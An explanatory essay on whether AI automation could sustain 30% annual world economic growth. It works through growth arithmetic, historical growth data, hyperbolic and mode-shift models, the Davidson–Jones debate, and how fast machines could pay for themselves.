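# Economic singularity: could AI sustain 30% annual growth?

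## What an economic singularity is and what 30% growth means

An economic singularity is a break after which growth accelerates sharply because machines do the work and research that people do now. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Economists took the word from writers on computing such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who used it for the moment when machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence. Economists use it more loosely. Some mean only that growth has passed a high threshold, while others mean that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

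The usual benchmark is growth of 30% a year for the whole world economy, roughly ten times the present rate. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a summary of research for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1% for 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

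### Output and what produces it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. This includes bread and haircuts, but not the flour used to make the bread. Real GDP is GDP corrected for price changes. If a country produces the same goods and services as the year before but charges 5% more for each, its GDP rises by 5% but its real GDP stays the same. Gross world product (GWP) is the real GDP of all countries added together.

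There is another way to arrive at GWP, which is to multiply the number of people by their average income. The two methods agree, roughly speaking, because whatever one person spends ends up as someone else's income. This makes it easier to see what 30% would involve. If the world's population grew by 1% in such a year, average income would have to rise by almost 29%. (That is an average, and it leaves open who gets the money.)

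A production function is an equation that links output to the inputs behind it. The standard version has two inputs. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other equipment they do it with. A third term, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists treat it as the measure of technology. With Y for output, A for TFP, K for capital and L for labour, a common form is

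Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

In a competitive economy, each input's exponent matches its share of national income, so the 0.7 here is the labour share. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, because a second copy of every factory, staffed by a second copy of every worker, would produce as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Adding the same amount of capital again raises it by a further 16% of the original level, and returns continue to diminish with each addition. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. The first billion, given to the workers who most need them, would raise output noticeably, but once ten billion exist, another billion would hardly matter because there would be no one left to use them.

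The same equation shows roughly how hard it would be to reach 30% growth. Output growth is approximately TFP growth, plus 0.3 times capital growth, plus 0.7 times labour growth. If capital grows by 30% a year, in line with output, and the labour force grows by 1%, capital contributes 9 percentage points and labour 0.7, so about 20 must come from TFP. According to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), American TFP grew by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. So as long as people do the work, TFP would have to grow about twenty times as fast as it did then. The discussion of 30% growth is mostly about AI because, if machines could do all of that work, the economy could build labour the way it builds capital. If both grew by 30% a year, output would too, even without TFP growth.

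### The arithmetic of 30%

An economy that grows at a rate r multiplies its output by (1 + r) each year, so after n years output is (1 + r)^n times its starting level. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
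| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

A century of growth at 3% multiplies output about 19-fold. At 30% the same increase takes a little over 11 years. (It is not exactly ten because the growth compounds; in logarithms, 30% is about nine times 3%.)

Davidson illustrates this with familiar technologies. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, they would have finished in seven years. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users would have taken four years. Not every sector has to speed up by the same factor. Fundamental physics could continue at its present pace if other sectors grew fast enough to bring total growth to 30%.

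*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a similar phrase, "a century in a decade", to describe technological progress rather than output. In its thought experiment, the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arrive within ten years of 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Technological progress could speed up without output keeping pace if laboratories produced inventions ten times faster but factories still took years to build. Output could also grow rapidly with little new technology if the economy copied existing machines in vast numbers.

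### Where to draw the line

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, describes the singularity as a boundary that information technology might cross, after which growth rises rapidly as improvements spread through the economy. To look for it in data, Nordhaus chose the time when economic growth crosses 20% a year. Tests on American data up to about 2015 suggested that this was not near. In an accompanying simulation, labour is constant, the productivity of computers and other information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. That elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other; when it is above one, production is possible in principle without labour. Simulated growth passes 20% at about the time when capital's share of income passes 80%, and exceeds the chart's range after some 70 years. The 20% threshold is a convenient marker,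 since growth is already accelerating before that point and nothing special happens there.

Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean growth in gross world product (GWP) of 30% a year. The term doesn't specify what causes the growth or what comes afterwards. Choosing 20% instead of 30% would matter fairly little, because both are far above any rate at which the world economy has grown. GWP would double every 3.8 years at 20% and every 2.6 years at 30%.

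Erdil and Besiroglu, two researchers at the group Epoch AI, tightened the definition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They call growth explosive when a year's real GWP exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing with the previous maximum excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rose to 95 the next year, output would grow 36% that year but remain below its earlier level. They also define output as statistical agencies measure it, provided the agencies work at least as well as those of today's richest economies and include new kinds of product. This condition guards against counting or missing growth because of bad statistics, though GDP has deeper problems as a measure when technology changes fast.

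Taken literally, Erdil and Besiroglu's definition needs only one such year, while Davidson's describes an economy that keeps doubling every two or three years. One route that Erdil and Besiroglu consider is a burst of automation that lifts output steeply and then fades, which would meet their definition but perhaps not Davidson's.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test, based on how abruptly growth speeds up. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes his definition of a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative, since a four-year doubling already means growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts checked historical estimates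 of GWP for doublings not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for those millennia are sparse, so this is only weak evidence that such jumps are rare.

### Accelerated growth and accelerating growth

An economy that moved from 3% to 30% annual growth and stayed there would have accelerated growth, meaning a higher but constant rate. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whether the rate is 3% or 30%. Growth is accelerating when the percentage rate itself keeps rising, even if it rises slowly. For example, Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), estimates that world growth took thousands of years to accelerate from 0.03% to 0.3% a year.

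Growth of 30% a year is not in itself a singularity, because output growing at that rate forever becomes enormous but is still finite on every date. This distinction affects what counts as evidence. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, as Davidson notes. That shows a large economy can sustain a high growth rate while it catches up with richer ones, but it is very little evidence of whether a growth rate can keep rising.

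*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory by Trammell and Korinek, sorts the possible long-run effects of AI by what happens to growth. AI might lower the growth rate. It might raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to something over 2%. Or it might set off one of two kinds of explosion, which the survey names after the types in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that, among earlier writers on the singularity, Vinge seems to have expected Type II and Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity in 2045, Type I.

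Their example of Type I starts from an economy in which machines perform every task in producing goods. Labour drops out of the production function and leaves Y = A × K. Returns to capital no longer diminish, since each new machine adds as much as the last. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, if a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, and if technology improves at a rate g, then output grows at

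g + s × A − d

and this rises as long as A does. Some made-up numbers show the pattern. Let s be 20%, d 5% and g 2%, and start A at 0.3. Growth is 3% at first, 9% after 35 years, 21% after 70 and 45% after 105. It passes 30% in about the 85th year and keeps going, yet there is no date at which output is infinite. Nordhaus's simulated economy behaves in the same way in the long run, so it too is a Type I case.

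### Infinite output at a finite date

Type II needs a stronger feedback, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy itself. This is hyperbolic growth: the larger the economy, the higher its percentage rate. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power b, where b is greater than zero. Write Y₀ for output today and g for today's growth rate. Then

(1/Y) × dY/dt = g × (Y/Y₀)^b

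Collecting the terms in Y on one side and integrating from today to time t gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − b × g × t)^(1/b)

The bracket starts at one and shrinks steadily. It reaches zero at t = 1/(b × g), when the right-hand side becomes infinite. With b = 0.5 and g = 3%, that is 67 years away. Aghion, Jones and Jones do the same calculation for technology instead of output, in a simplified model of an economy where AI has replaced all human researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu write the equation as dY/dt proportional to Y^c, where c equals 1 + b and is greater than one.

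The growth rate along this path is g / (1 − b × g × t). It reaches ten times its starting value when the bracket has fallen to 0.1, and so nine-tenths of the way to the singularity, whatever b is. Starting from 3%:

| b | Growth reaches 30% after | Output at that point | Output infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 120 years | 10,000 times today's | 133 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years | 100 times today's | 67 years |
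| 1 | 30 years | 10 times today's | 33 years |
| 2 | 15 years | 3.2 times today's | 17 years |

(These are instantaneous rates. A steady 30% of this kind would compound to 35% over a full year.)

Each doubling of output is faster than the one before by a factor of 2^b. With b = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 20 years, the second 14 and the third 10. The doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^b years, which is four years or less as long as b is no greater than 2. By Christiano's test, hyperbolic growth therefore counts as a slow takeoff unless the feedback is very strong, even though it ends in a singularity.

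Critics have distrusted any model that predicts infinite output, which nobody expects. Davidson answers that every model holds only within limits. Such an equation will stop applying before output is infinite, for instance when the economy runs into physical constraints, but it may still be informative until then. That seems right, but it leaves open how early the equation fails. The value of b matters here because it determines how much the economy has to grow before its growth rate reaches 30%. It has to grow only tenfold if b is 1, but ten-thousandfold if b is 0.25, and a constraint that took hold before then could end the acceleration before growth became explosive.

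## How fast economies have grown, and why growth once sped up

The world economy has never grown at anything like 30% a year. Its fastest sustained growth came in the quarter-century after 1950, when output rose by just under 5% a year. Before 1700, growth was too slow to notice within a lifetime.

Such figures usually come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) estimates output and population at a series of dates since the year 1. The rates in this table, except those in the last two rows, are calculated from his estimates.

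| Period | World output, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.07% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.54% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | about 2.5% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | about 2.6% |

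(World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, as David Roodman noted in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, and this works out at 3.7% a year. The 2025 figure is the International Monetary Fund's. The rates per person in these two rows assume population growth of 1.2% and 0.9%. The sources weight prices differently, so small gaps between the last rows and the earlier ones mean little.)

Until 1820 the world economy grew mainly because there were more people. Between 1000 and 1820 population roughly quadrupled while average income rose by about 50%, according to the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, a summary of Maddison's work. Researchers continuing that work have found pockets of earlier growth but still date the world economy's acceleration to after 1820. Average income in 2020 was almost fourteen times its 1820 level, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's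 *The Maddison Project* (2024). That is growth of only 1.3% a year. At 30% a year, output would grow by the same factor in ten years.

### Britain, the United States and the countries that caught up

The Industrial Revolution is hard to see in British growth rates at first. Maddison's estimates imply that between 1700 and 1820, British output grew by 1.0% a year in total and 0.26% per person, which would double income per person in about 270 years. The same estimates imply growth of 0.28% a year per person over the two centuries before 1700. The 120-year average could hide faster growth in the final decades, but even between 1820 and 1870, as railways spread across the country, output per person grew by only 1.3% a year. The historian Jan de Vries, whom Maddison quotes, concluded that neither production nor consumption accelerated sharply during the century of the Industrial Revolution.

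The United States later became the richest large economy. Its output per person has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Maddison's figures give 1.8% for 1870–1913, 1.6% for 1913–1950, 2.5% for 1950–1973 and 1.9% for 1973–2001. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during this time, but none moved the rate far from 2% for long. Total output grew faster because the population was also growing.

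Much higher rates have occurred only in countries that were catching up with richer ones. Japan's output grew by 9.3% a year between 1950 and 1973, and South Korea's grew by roughly 9% a year for about three decades from the early 1960s.

| Episode | Growth per year | Shortfall from 30% | Years needed to grow by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700–1820 | 1.0% | 29 points | 26 |
| Britain, 1820–1870 | 2.1% | 28 points | 13 |
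| United States, 1870–2001 | 3.4% | 27 points | 8 |
| World, 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 25 points | 5.5 |
| South Korea, early 1960s to early 1990s | about 9% | 21 points | 3 |
| Japan, 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 21 points | 3 |
| China, 1979–2018 | 9.5% | 20.5 points | 3 |

So the fastest sustained growth on record took about three years to raise output as much as explosive growth would in one. These countries could also install machines and methods that others had already invented, and their growth slowed as the gap closed. Japan's fell to 2.7% a year between 1973 and 2001. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. Poor countries could still catch up, but this would not sustain 30% growth for long. In 2001, American output per person was 4.6 times the world average. Raising every country to the American level would have multiplied world output by 4.6, which growth of 30% a year would do in less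 than six years.

### More people, more ideas

Why did growth speed up at all? The leading explanation is a feedback between population and technology. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known version, which has four steps:

1. Everyone has some small chance of thinking of something useful, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.
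2. An invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. Once one farmer has designed a better plough, every farmer can have one.
3. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
4. With more food, more children survive, until the land is so crowded that income per person is back where it began. There are now more people to have ideas.

The equations show why this leads to accelerating growth rather than steady growth. Write P for population and A for technology. Land is fixed, so output is A × P^a, where a is less than one because each extra pair of hands adds less on the same fields. Income per person is then A × P^(a−1). Population grows until income has fallen to m, the level at which births and deaths balance, so

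P = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

If landowners receive a third of income, a is two-thirds and the exponent is 3. Technology that is 1% better therefore supports about 3% more people. Since ideas arrive in proportion to the number of people, technology grows at a rate q × P, where q stands for the inventiveness of the average person. Putting the two together, population grows at a rate of

q × P/(1−a)

This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1. Population growth still accelerates under the weaker assumption that each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with P^(2/3) rather than with P.

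Capital can be part of the same loop. In an example of Roodman's, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one, tripling each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have grown only as fast as the other inputs.

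Some evidence supports the separate steps. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the fourth step by comparing countries over the years 1 to 1500. Countries with better technology or more fertile land had denser populations, but not noticeably higher incomes.

Kremer tested the whole loop on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population, population growth would not have risen with population.

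A second test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. If larger populations have more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them, and they had. In about 1500 the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania lacked tools that mainland Australians had, such as the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the odds of five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120.

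This is suggestive but weak evidence, because there are only five regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model also predicts the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. To reproduce the density of the Old World, Kremer had to assume a feedback about six times as strong as the one in the world population data. Even then, the model put the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the actual estimate.

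### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's model can also explain why the acceleration stopped. A population can grow only so fast, however much food there is. While technology improved slowly, population kept pace and income per person stayed low. Once technology improved faster than the population could grow, income per person began to rise. People in richer societies have fewer children, a shift called the demographic transition. Parents' time is worth more when wages are high, and they spend more on each child's education.

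Davidson dates the break to about 1880, after which more output no longer led to more people in the richest economies. World population growth kept rising for some decades as death rates fell in poorer countries. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since more than halved. If population growth still followed Kremer's line, a world of over eight billion people would be growing by more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

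In the data Davidson uses, the growth rate of world output first exceeded 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. On a hyperbolic path, each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the previous one, so the next should have taken about 50 years and brought growth to 30% in the 1950s. Instead, US output per person grew at a steady 2% or so a year. The number of researchers kept growing, but each further advance took more research than the last.

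Davidson's argument about AI starts from this break. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, an economy could again turn output into more ideas, by building more AI systems instead of raising more children.

### Dates from fitted curves

Several people have extended the old acceleration into the future anyway. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the time of Christ and announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. His own slope, applied to the three billion people of 1960, gives nearly the same date, about 2023, if one ignores the demographic transition.

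Roodman repeated the exercise with output, as a better guide than population to an economy's capacity to innovate. The series runs from 10,000 BC, with four million people producing an assumed $400 each, to 2019. The model includes random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, whose effects carry forward, so history could have gone very differently. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527 when the model starts from 10,000 BC. It is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, when the model starts from actual output in 2019.

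Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable. The world economy is already well off his fitted curve, which implies growth of more than 6% in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, while the actual rate has been closer to 3%. The curve would pass 30% growth in about 2041. The curve's growth rates follow from the formula for a hyperbolic path, on which the growth rate equals 1/b divided by the number of years left before the singularity. Roodman's curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which makes b about 0.56.

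In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took a different view of the same history. He supposed that the growth rate had stayed roughly constant for very long periods and had jumped only a few times. In his account, a faster mode of growth starts in a small part of the economy and continues at its own pace until it dominates the whole. His preferred model has three such modes, blended so that each transition can be sudden or gradual.

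| Mode | Doubling time of output | Growth per year | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

The date is 2020 because, in the model, the Industrial Revolution is a very slow transition that was only half complete by then. Growth in each mode is roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. If another mode followed with a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimated the timing of the next mode from how much the economy had grown in earlier ones. One way of counting gave 1976 and 1996, both already past, and another gave 2067 and 2075.

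These forecasts are very fragile. They rest on two past transitions, or three if one counts the evolution of animal brains, as Hanson does. In a simpler version that adds four exponential curves together, output doubles every 15 years in the industrial mode and in anything from about three weeks to four years in the next. The slowest of these would not count as explosive. The preferred model also shares a problem with Roodman's. Halfway through the transition, growth should be about halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or between 5% and 6% in 2020. The world economy grew at little more than half that rate around 2020.

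Another essay from the same year, Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), extended a trend in saving rather than output. The trend pointed to a date of about 2150, but it was based on only four data points, one of them very crude.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Nobody measured world output in 4000 BC, and for most of history the output figures are largely population figures in another form. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, started from population estimates and inferred income per person from them. Roodman's series also begins with a population estimate, multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. The population figures come mostly from one atlas, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer took most of his early figures from this atlas, Hanson's series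 also relies on it, and Roodman's starts from the same four million people in 10,000 BC, so their results are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Kremer had a fair answer to part of this. Random errors in the data would tend to hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. If the atlas makers had a theory in mind, it was that population rose after great inventions and then levelled off, which would also make a smooth acceleration less likely to appear in their estimates. Three other sets of estimates also showed growth rising with population. However wrong the early figures are, growth was certainly tiny then and is much larger now.

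But the early figures in Kremer's table matter a great deal for the shape of the path in between, and they support the theory less than the regression suggests. Population grew by 0.07% a year between 4000 and 3000 BC, when the world had 7 to 14 million people, and at the same rate between the year 1 and 1600, when it had hundreds of millions. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have risen more than tenfold. This barely affects the regression, because all growth rates before 1700 are close to zero compared with those of the twentieth century. Hanson's model, which has a single farming mode with a constant growth rate, describes these millennia better.

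Hanson's comparison supports the same conclusion. The three-mode model has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the three-mode model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also tested one version, the sum of four exponentials, by fitting it only to the years before 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and output grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth.

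Roodman ran a similar check on the smooth model, fitting it to the data up to each date and then calculating how likely the next value was. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths from 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while those since 1990 have all been low. If the model were right, high and low values would have been scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

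On balance, a few jumps in the growth rate fit the historical record at least as well as a smooth acceleration, and they fit the farming era better. This matters more for predicting when growth might speed up again than for judging whether it could, because a hyperbolic curve implies particular dates, while a jump could happen soon or never. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if industry was a new mode of growth, there could in principle be another, even faster one.

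### Three percentage points or a factor of ten

Davidson takes 30% growth seriously partly because growth has already risen tenfold twice, from 0.03% to 0.3% and then to 3%, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, objected to this argument in a review of Davidson's report.

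Benjamin Jones objects that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.3%, it has risen tenfold. If it was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and any future rate would have a precedent. In every case, though, the gain is about three percentage points, and growth has never risen by anything close to the further 27 points that explosive growth requires.

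Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive to the starting rate and gave the ratio less weight, but he still defended it. He imagined economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. An economist who trusted differences would have wrongly doubted it, because growth had only ever risen by about 0.3 points, whereas one who trusted ratios would have thought it possible. He also argued that the starting rate should be one that societies kept up for several doublings of output, which rules out choosing a figure arbitrarily close to zero.

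The second reply does make the ratio definite, but it is nearly forty, not ten. In Kremer's table, world population grew by an average of 0.08% a year between 4000 BC and 1600, doubling about six times, and output per person rose very little. Growth has since risen to 3%. Another rise of the same proportion would take it to more than 100% a year, far beyond what Davidson set out to defend. Jones seems right that the ratio is a poor guide to how far growth could rise.

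The story about 1600 is a stronger objection. Farming had raised the growth rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who took that as the largest possible increase would have ruled out the increase of the industrial era, which was nearly forty times as large. This is the only test the historical record offers of the rule that future increases will resemble past ones, and the rule failed badly. Jones's argument does show that 30% growth would be new, and that the case for it has to rest on a mechanism that could produce it.

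Jones and Davidson were closer on how long such growth might last. Jones pointed out that growth of 30% a year for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer, which Jones rounded up to a thousand, while American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answered that much of humanity's early progress had gone into supporting more people instead of richer ones, and that ten years at 30% would bring roughly the progress of the past century. Jones partly accepted this. A century of 30% growth would multiply income 250 billion times, which Jones considered a singularity for all practical purposes, but Jones found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible.

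## How machines that replace workers could raise growth

If machines could do all the work that people do, an economy could grow by building more machines, including the ones that build machines. This is the simplest mechanism that could produce 30% growth, and it doesn't require new ideas to arrive any faster. Whether the economy grew at 3% or 30% would depend on how much of its output it invested and how quickly its machines produced enough to cover their cost.

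### Why capital needs workers

Economists usually start from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. With s again for the fraction of output that the economy invests and d for the fraction of capital that wears out, capital grows at

s × Y/K − d

Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output each year, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Investment adds 8% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows 3% a year. If better technology and a larger workforce keep output growing at 3% too, capital stays at 2.5 years of output and the economy can keep growing at this rate indefinitely.

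If the economy doubles its investment to 40% of output, capital growth jumps from 3% to 11%. Output growth rises only to 5.4%, because capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function. Capital is now growing faster than output, so each year's investment adds a smaller percentage to the capital stock. Half of the adjustment takes about 12 years. Eventually growth returns to 3%, with capital worth five years of output and the economy about 35% larger than it would have been. The extra saving raises output once but doesn't permanently raise growth, because there are too few new workers to run the new machines. Sustained growth has therefore needed technology that makes each worker more productive, as Trammell and Korinek point out.

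### When machines supply the labour

In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines can replace workers perfectly:

Y = A × K + B × L

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, and B is what a worker produces. If machines made only machines, A would be the number each could build in a year. As capital accumulates, the human contribution, B × L, becomes negligible. Output is then approximately A × K, as in the Type I explosion, but A is constant, so output grows at a steady rate of s × A − d.

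Full automation allows growth to continue without better technology or more people, but doesn't by itself make it any faster. With 20% of output invested, capital worth 2.5 years of output and 5% depreciation, growth is still 3% a year. But under full automation, more investment or cheaper machines raise growth permanently, instead of for a decade or two.

| Value of capital | Growth if 20% of output is investment | If 50% is | If 80% is |
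|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years of output | 0% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 2.5 years | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| 1.5 years | 8% | 28% | 48% |
| 1 year | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| 6 months | 35% | 95% | 155% |

If an economy invests 20% of its output, growing 30% a year requires a capital stock worth only about seven months of output. If it invests half, the capital stock can be worth about 17 months of output. With capital at its present level of 2.5 years of output, the economy would have to invest 87.5% of its output.

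Even sceptics accept this logic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that such growth is very unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but they also show that a slightly extended Solow model, of the kind they teach undergraduates, produces explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. They object to the model's assumptions, beginning with fast automation across the whole economy.

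Machines could raise growth even if they cannot easily replace workers at first. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour can each be essential at any given level of automation. As this economy grows, it accumulates data and capital, which widen the range of tasks that machines can do. Labour gradually loses its importance, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

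How fast consumption grows depends on which goods the machines can make. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines without workers, but producing consumer goods still takes labor. If the exponents for consumer goods were like those in today's production function, 30% annual growth in capital would raise consumption by only about 9% a year.

### Could machines pay for themselves in months?

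Dividing the value of capital by annual output gives a kind of payback period, the time capital takes to produce its own value. So could robots, factories and data centres pay for themselves within 7 to 17 months?

Some machines that replace workers could plausibly pay for themselves within months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), imagines a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the best humanoid robots of 2025 at about $100,000, which would take 20 weeks to recover on the same terms. Both calculations assume a robot that can do everything a worker does, and no robot on sale can yet do that.

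The calculation for data centres is similar. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time of *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI, cost $30,000 to $40,000 and performed about 10^15 operations a second. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about as many. If software used those operations as well as the brain does, a chip doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock could earn back its price in six to eight weeks. This calculation makes a very large assumption about software and leaves out the cost of the building, cooling and electricity.

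A payback period of six weeks for one robot does not mean six weeks for the economy. Robots also need buildings, tools and power lines, and the millionth robot earns less than the first. Another of Trammell and Korinek's models allows for this by dividing capital into equipment and machine workers. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, the economy does best to put 30% of its capital into equipment and 70% into machine workers. If equipment is as productive as capital is today, output per unit of capital works out at

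0.53 / c^0.7

where c is the payback period of a machine worker in years, at today's wages. The table applies this to the two robot prices, with 5% depreciation.

| Machine worker | Payback at $30 an hour | All capital, in months of output | Growth, investing 20% | Growth, investing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, day and night | 6 weeks | 5 | 43% | 115% |
| $100,000, day and night | 20 weeks | 12 | 16% | 47% |
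| $30,000, 40 hours a week | 25 weeks | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| $100,000, 40 hours a week | 83 weeks | 31 | 3% | 14% |

For the economy to grow 30% a year, a machine worker would have to pay for itself in about nine weeks if the economy invested 20% of its output, or in eight months if it invested half. The cheap robot would pay for itself within nine weeks, but only if it worked day and night. The expensive one, working human hours, would take more than eight months.

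Two of this table's assumptions are generous. Thirty dollars an hour is a rich-country wage, but the benchmark covers the whole world. World labour income of around $50 trillion, shared among 3.6 billion workers, comes to about $7 an hour. At that wage even the cheap robot needs about six months of continuous work, which puts it close to the third row. Depreciation of 5% is also low for robots and chips. If capital as a whole wore out at 20% a year, every growth rate in the table would be 15 points lower.

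A deeper problem is how many machine workers the economy can use. In the first row, each unit of equipment has about 70 times as many workers as today. Round-the-clock shifts would absorb some of them, but it is hard to see how the economy would use them all. At the other extreme, if each machine worker needed as much equipment as a person has now, robots would add so little to the total cost of capital that their price would hardly matter. Capital would still be worth about 2.6 years of output, and investing 20% of output would give growth of just under 3%. The same cheap robot can therefore give growth of 3% or 43%, depending on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

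### Counting the inputs industry by industry

Binder avoids this question by assuming today's methods of production and calculating how fast they could reproduce themselves. Official input-output tables show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and companion tables show the equipment and buildings each held. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace the workers, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it reinvested all its output.

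If machines replaced workers, the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months, or grow about 52% a year. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would change little, since they are a small part of the total cost.

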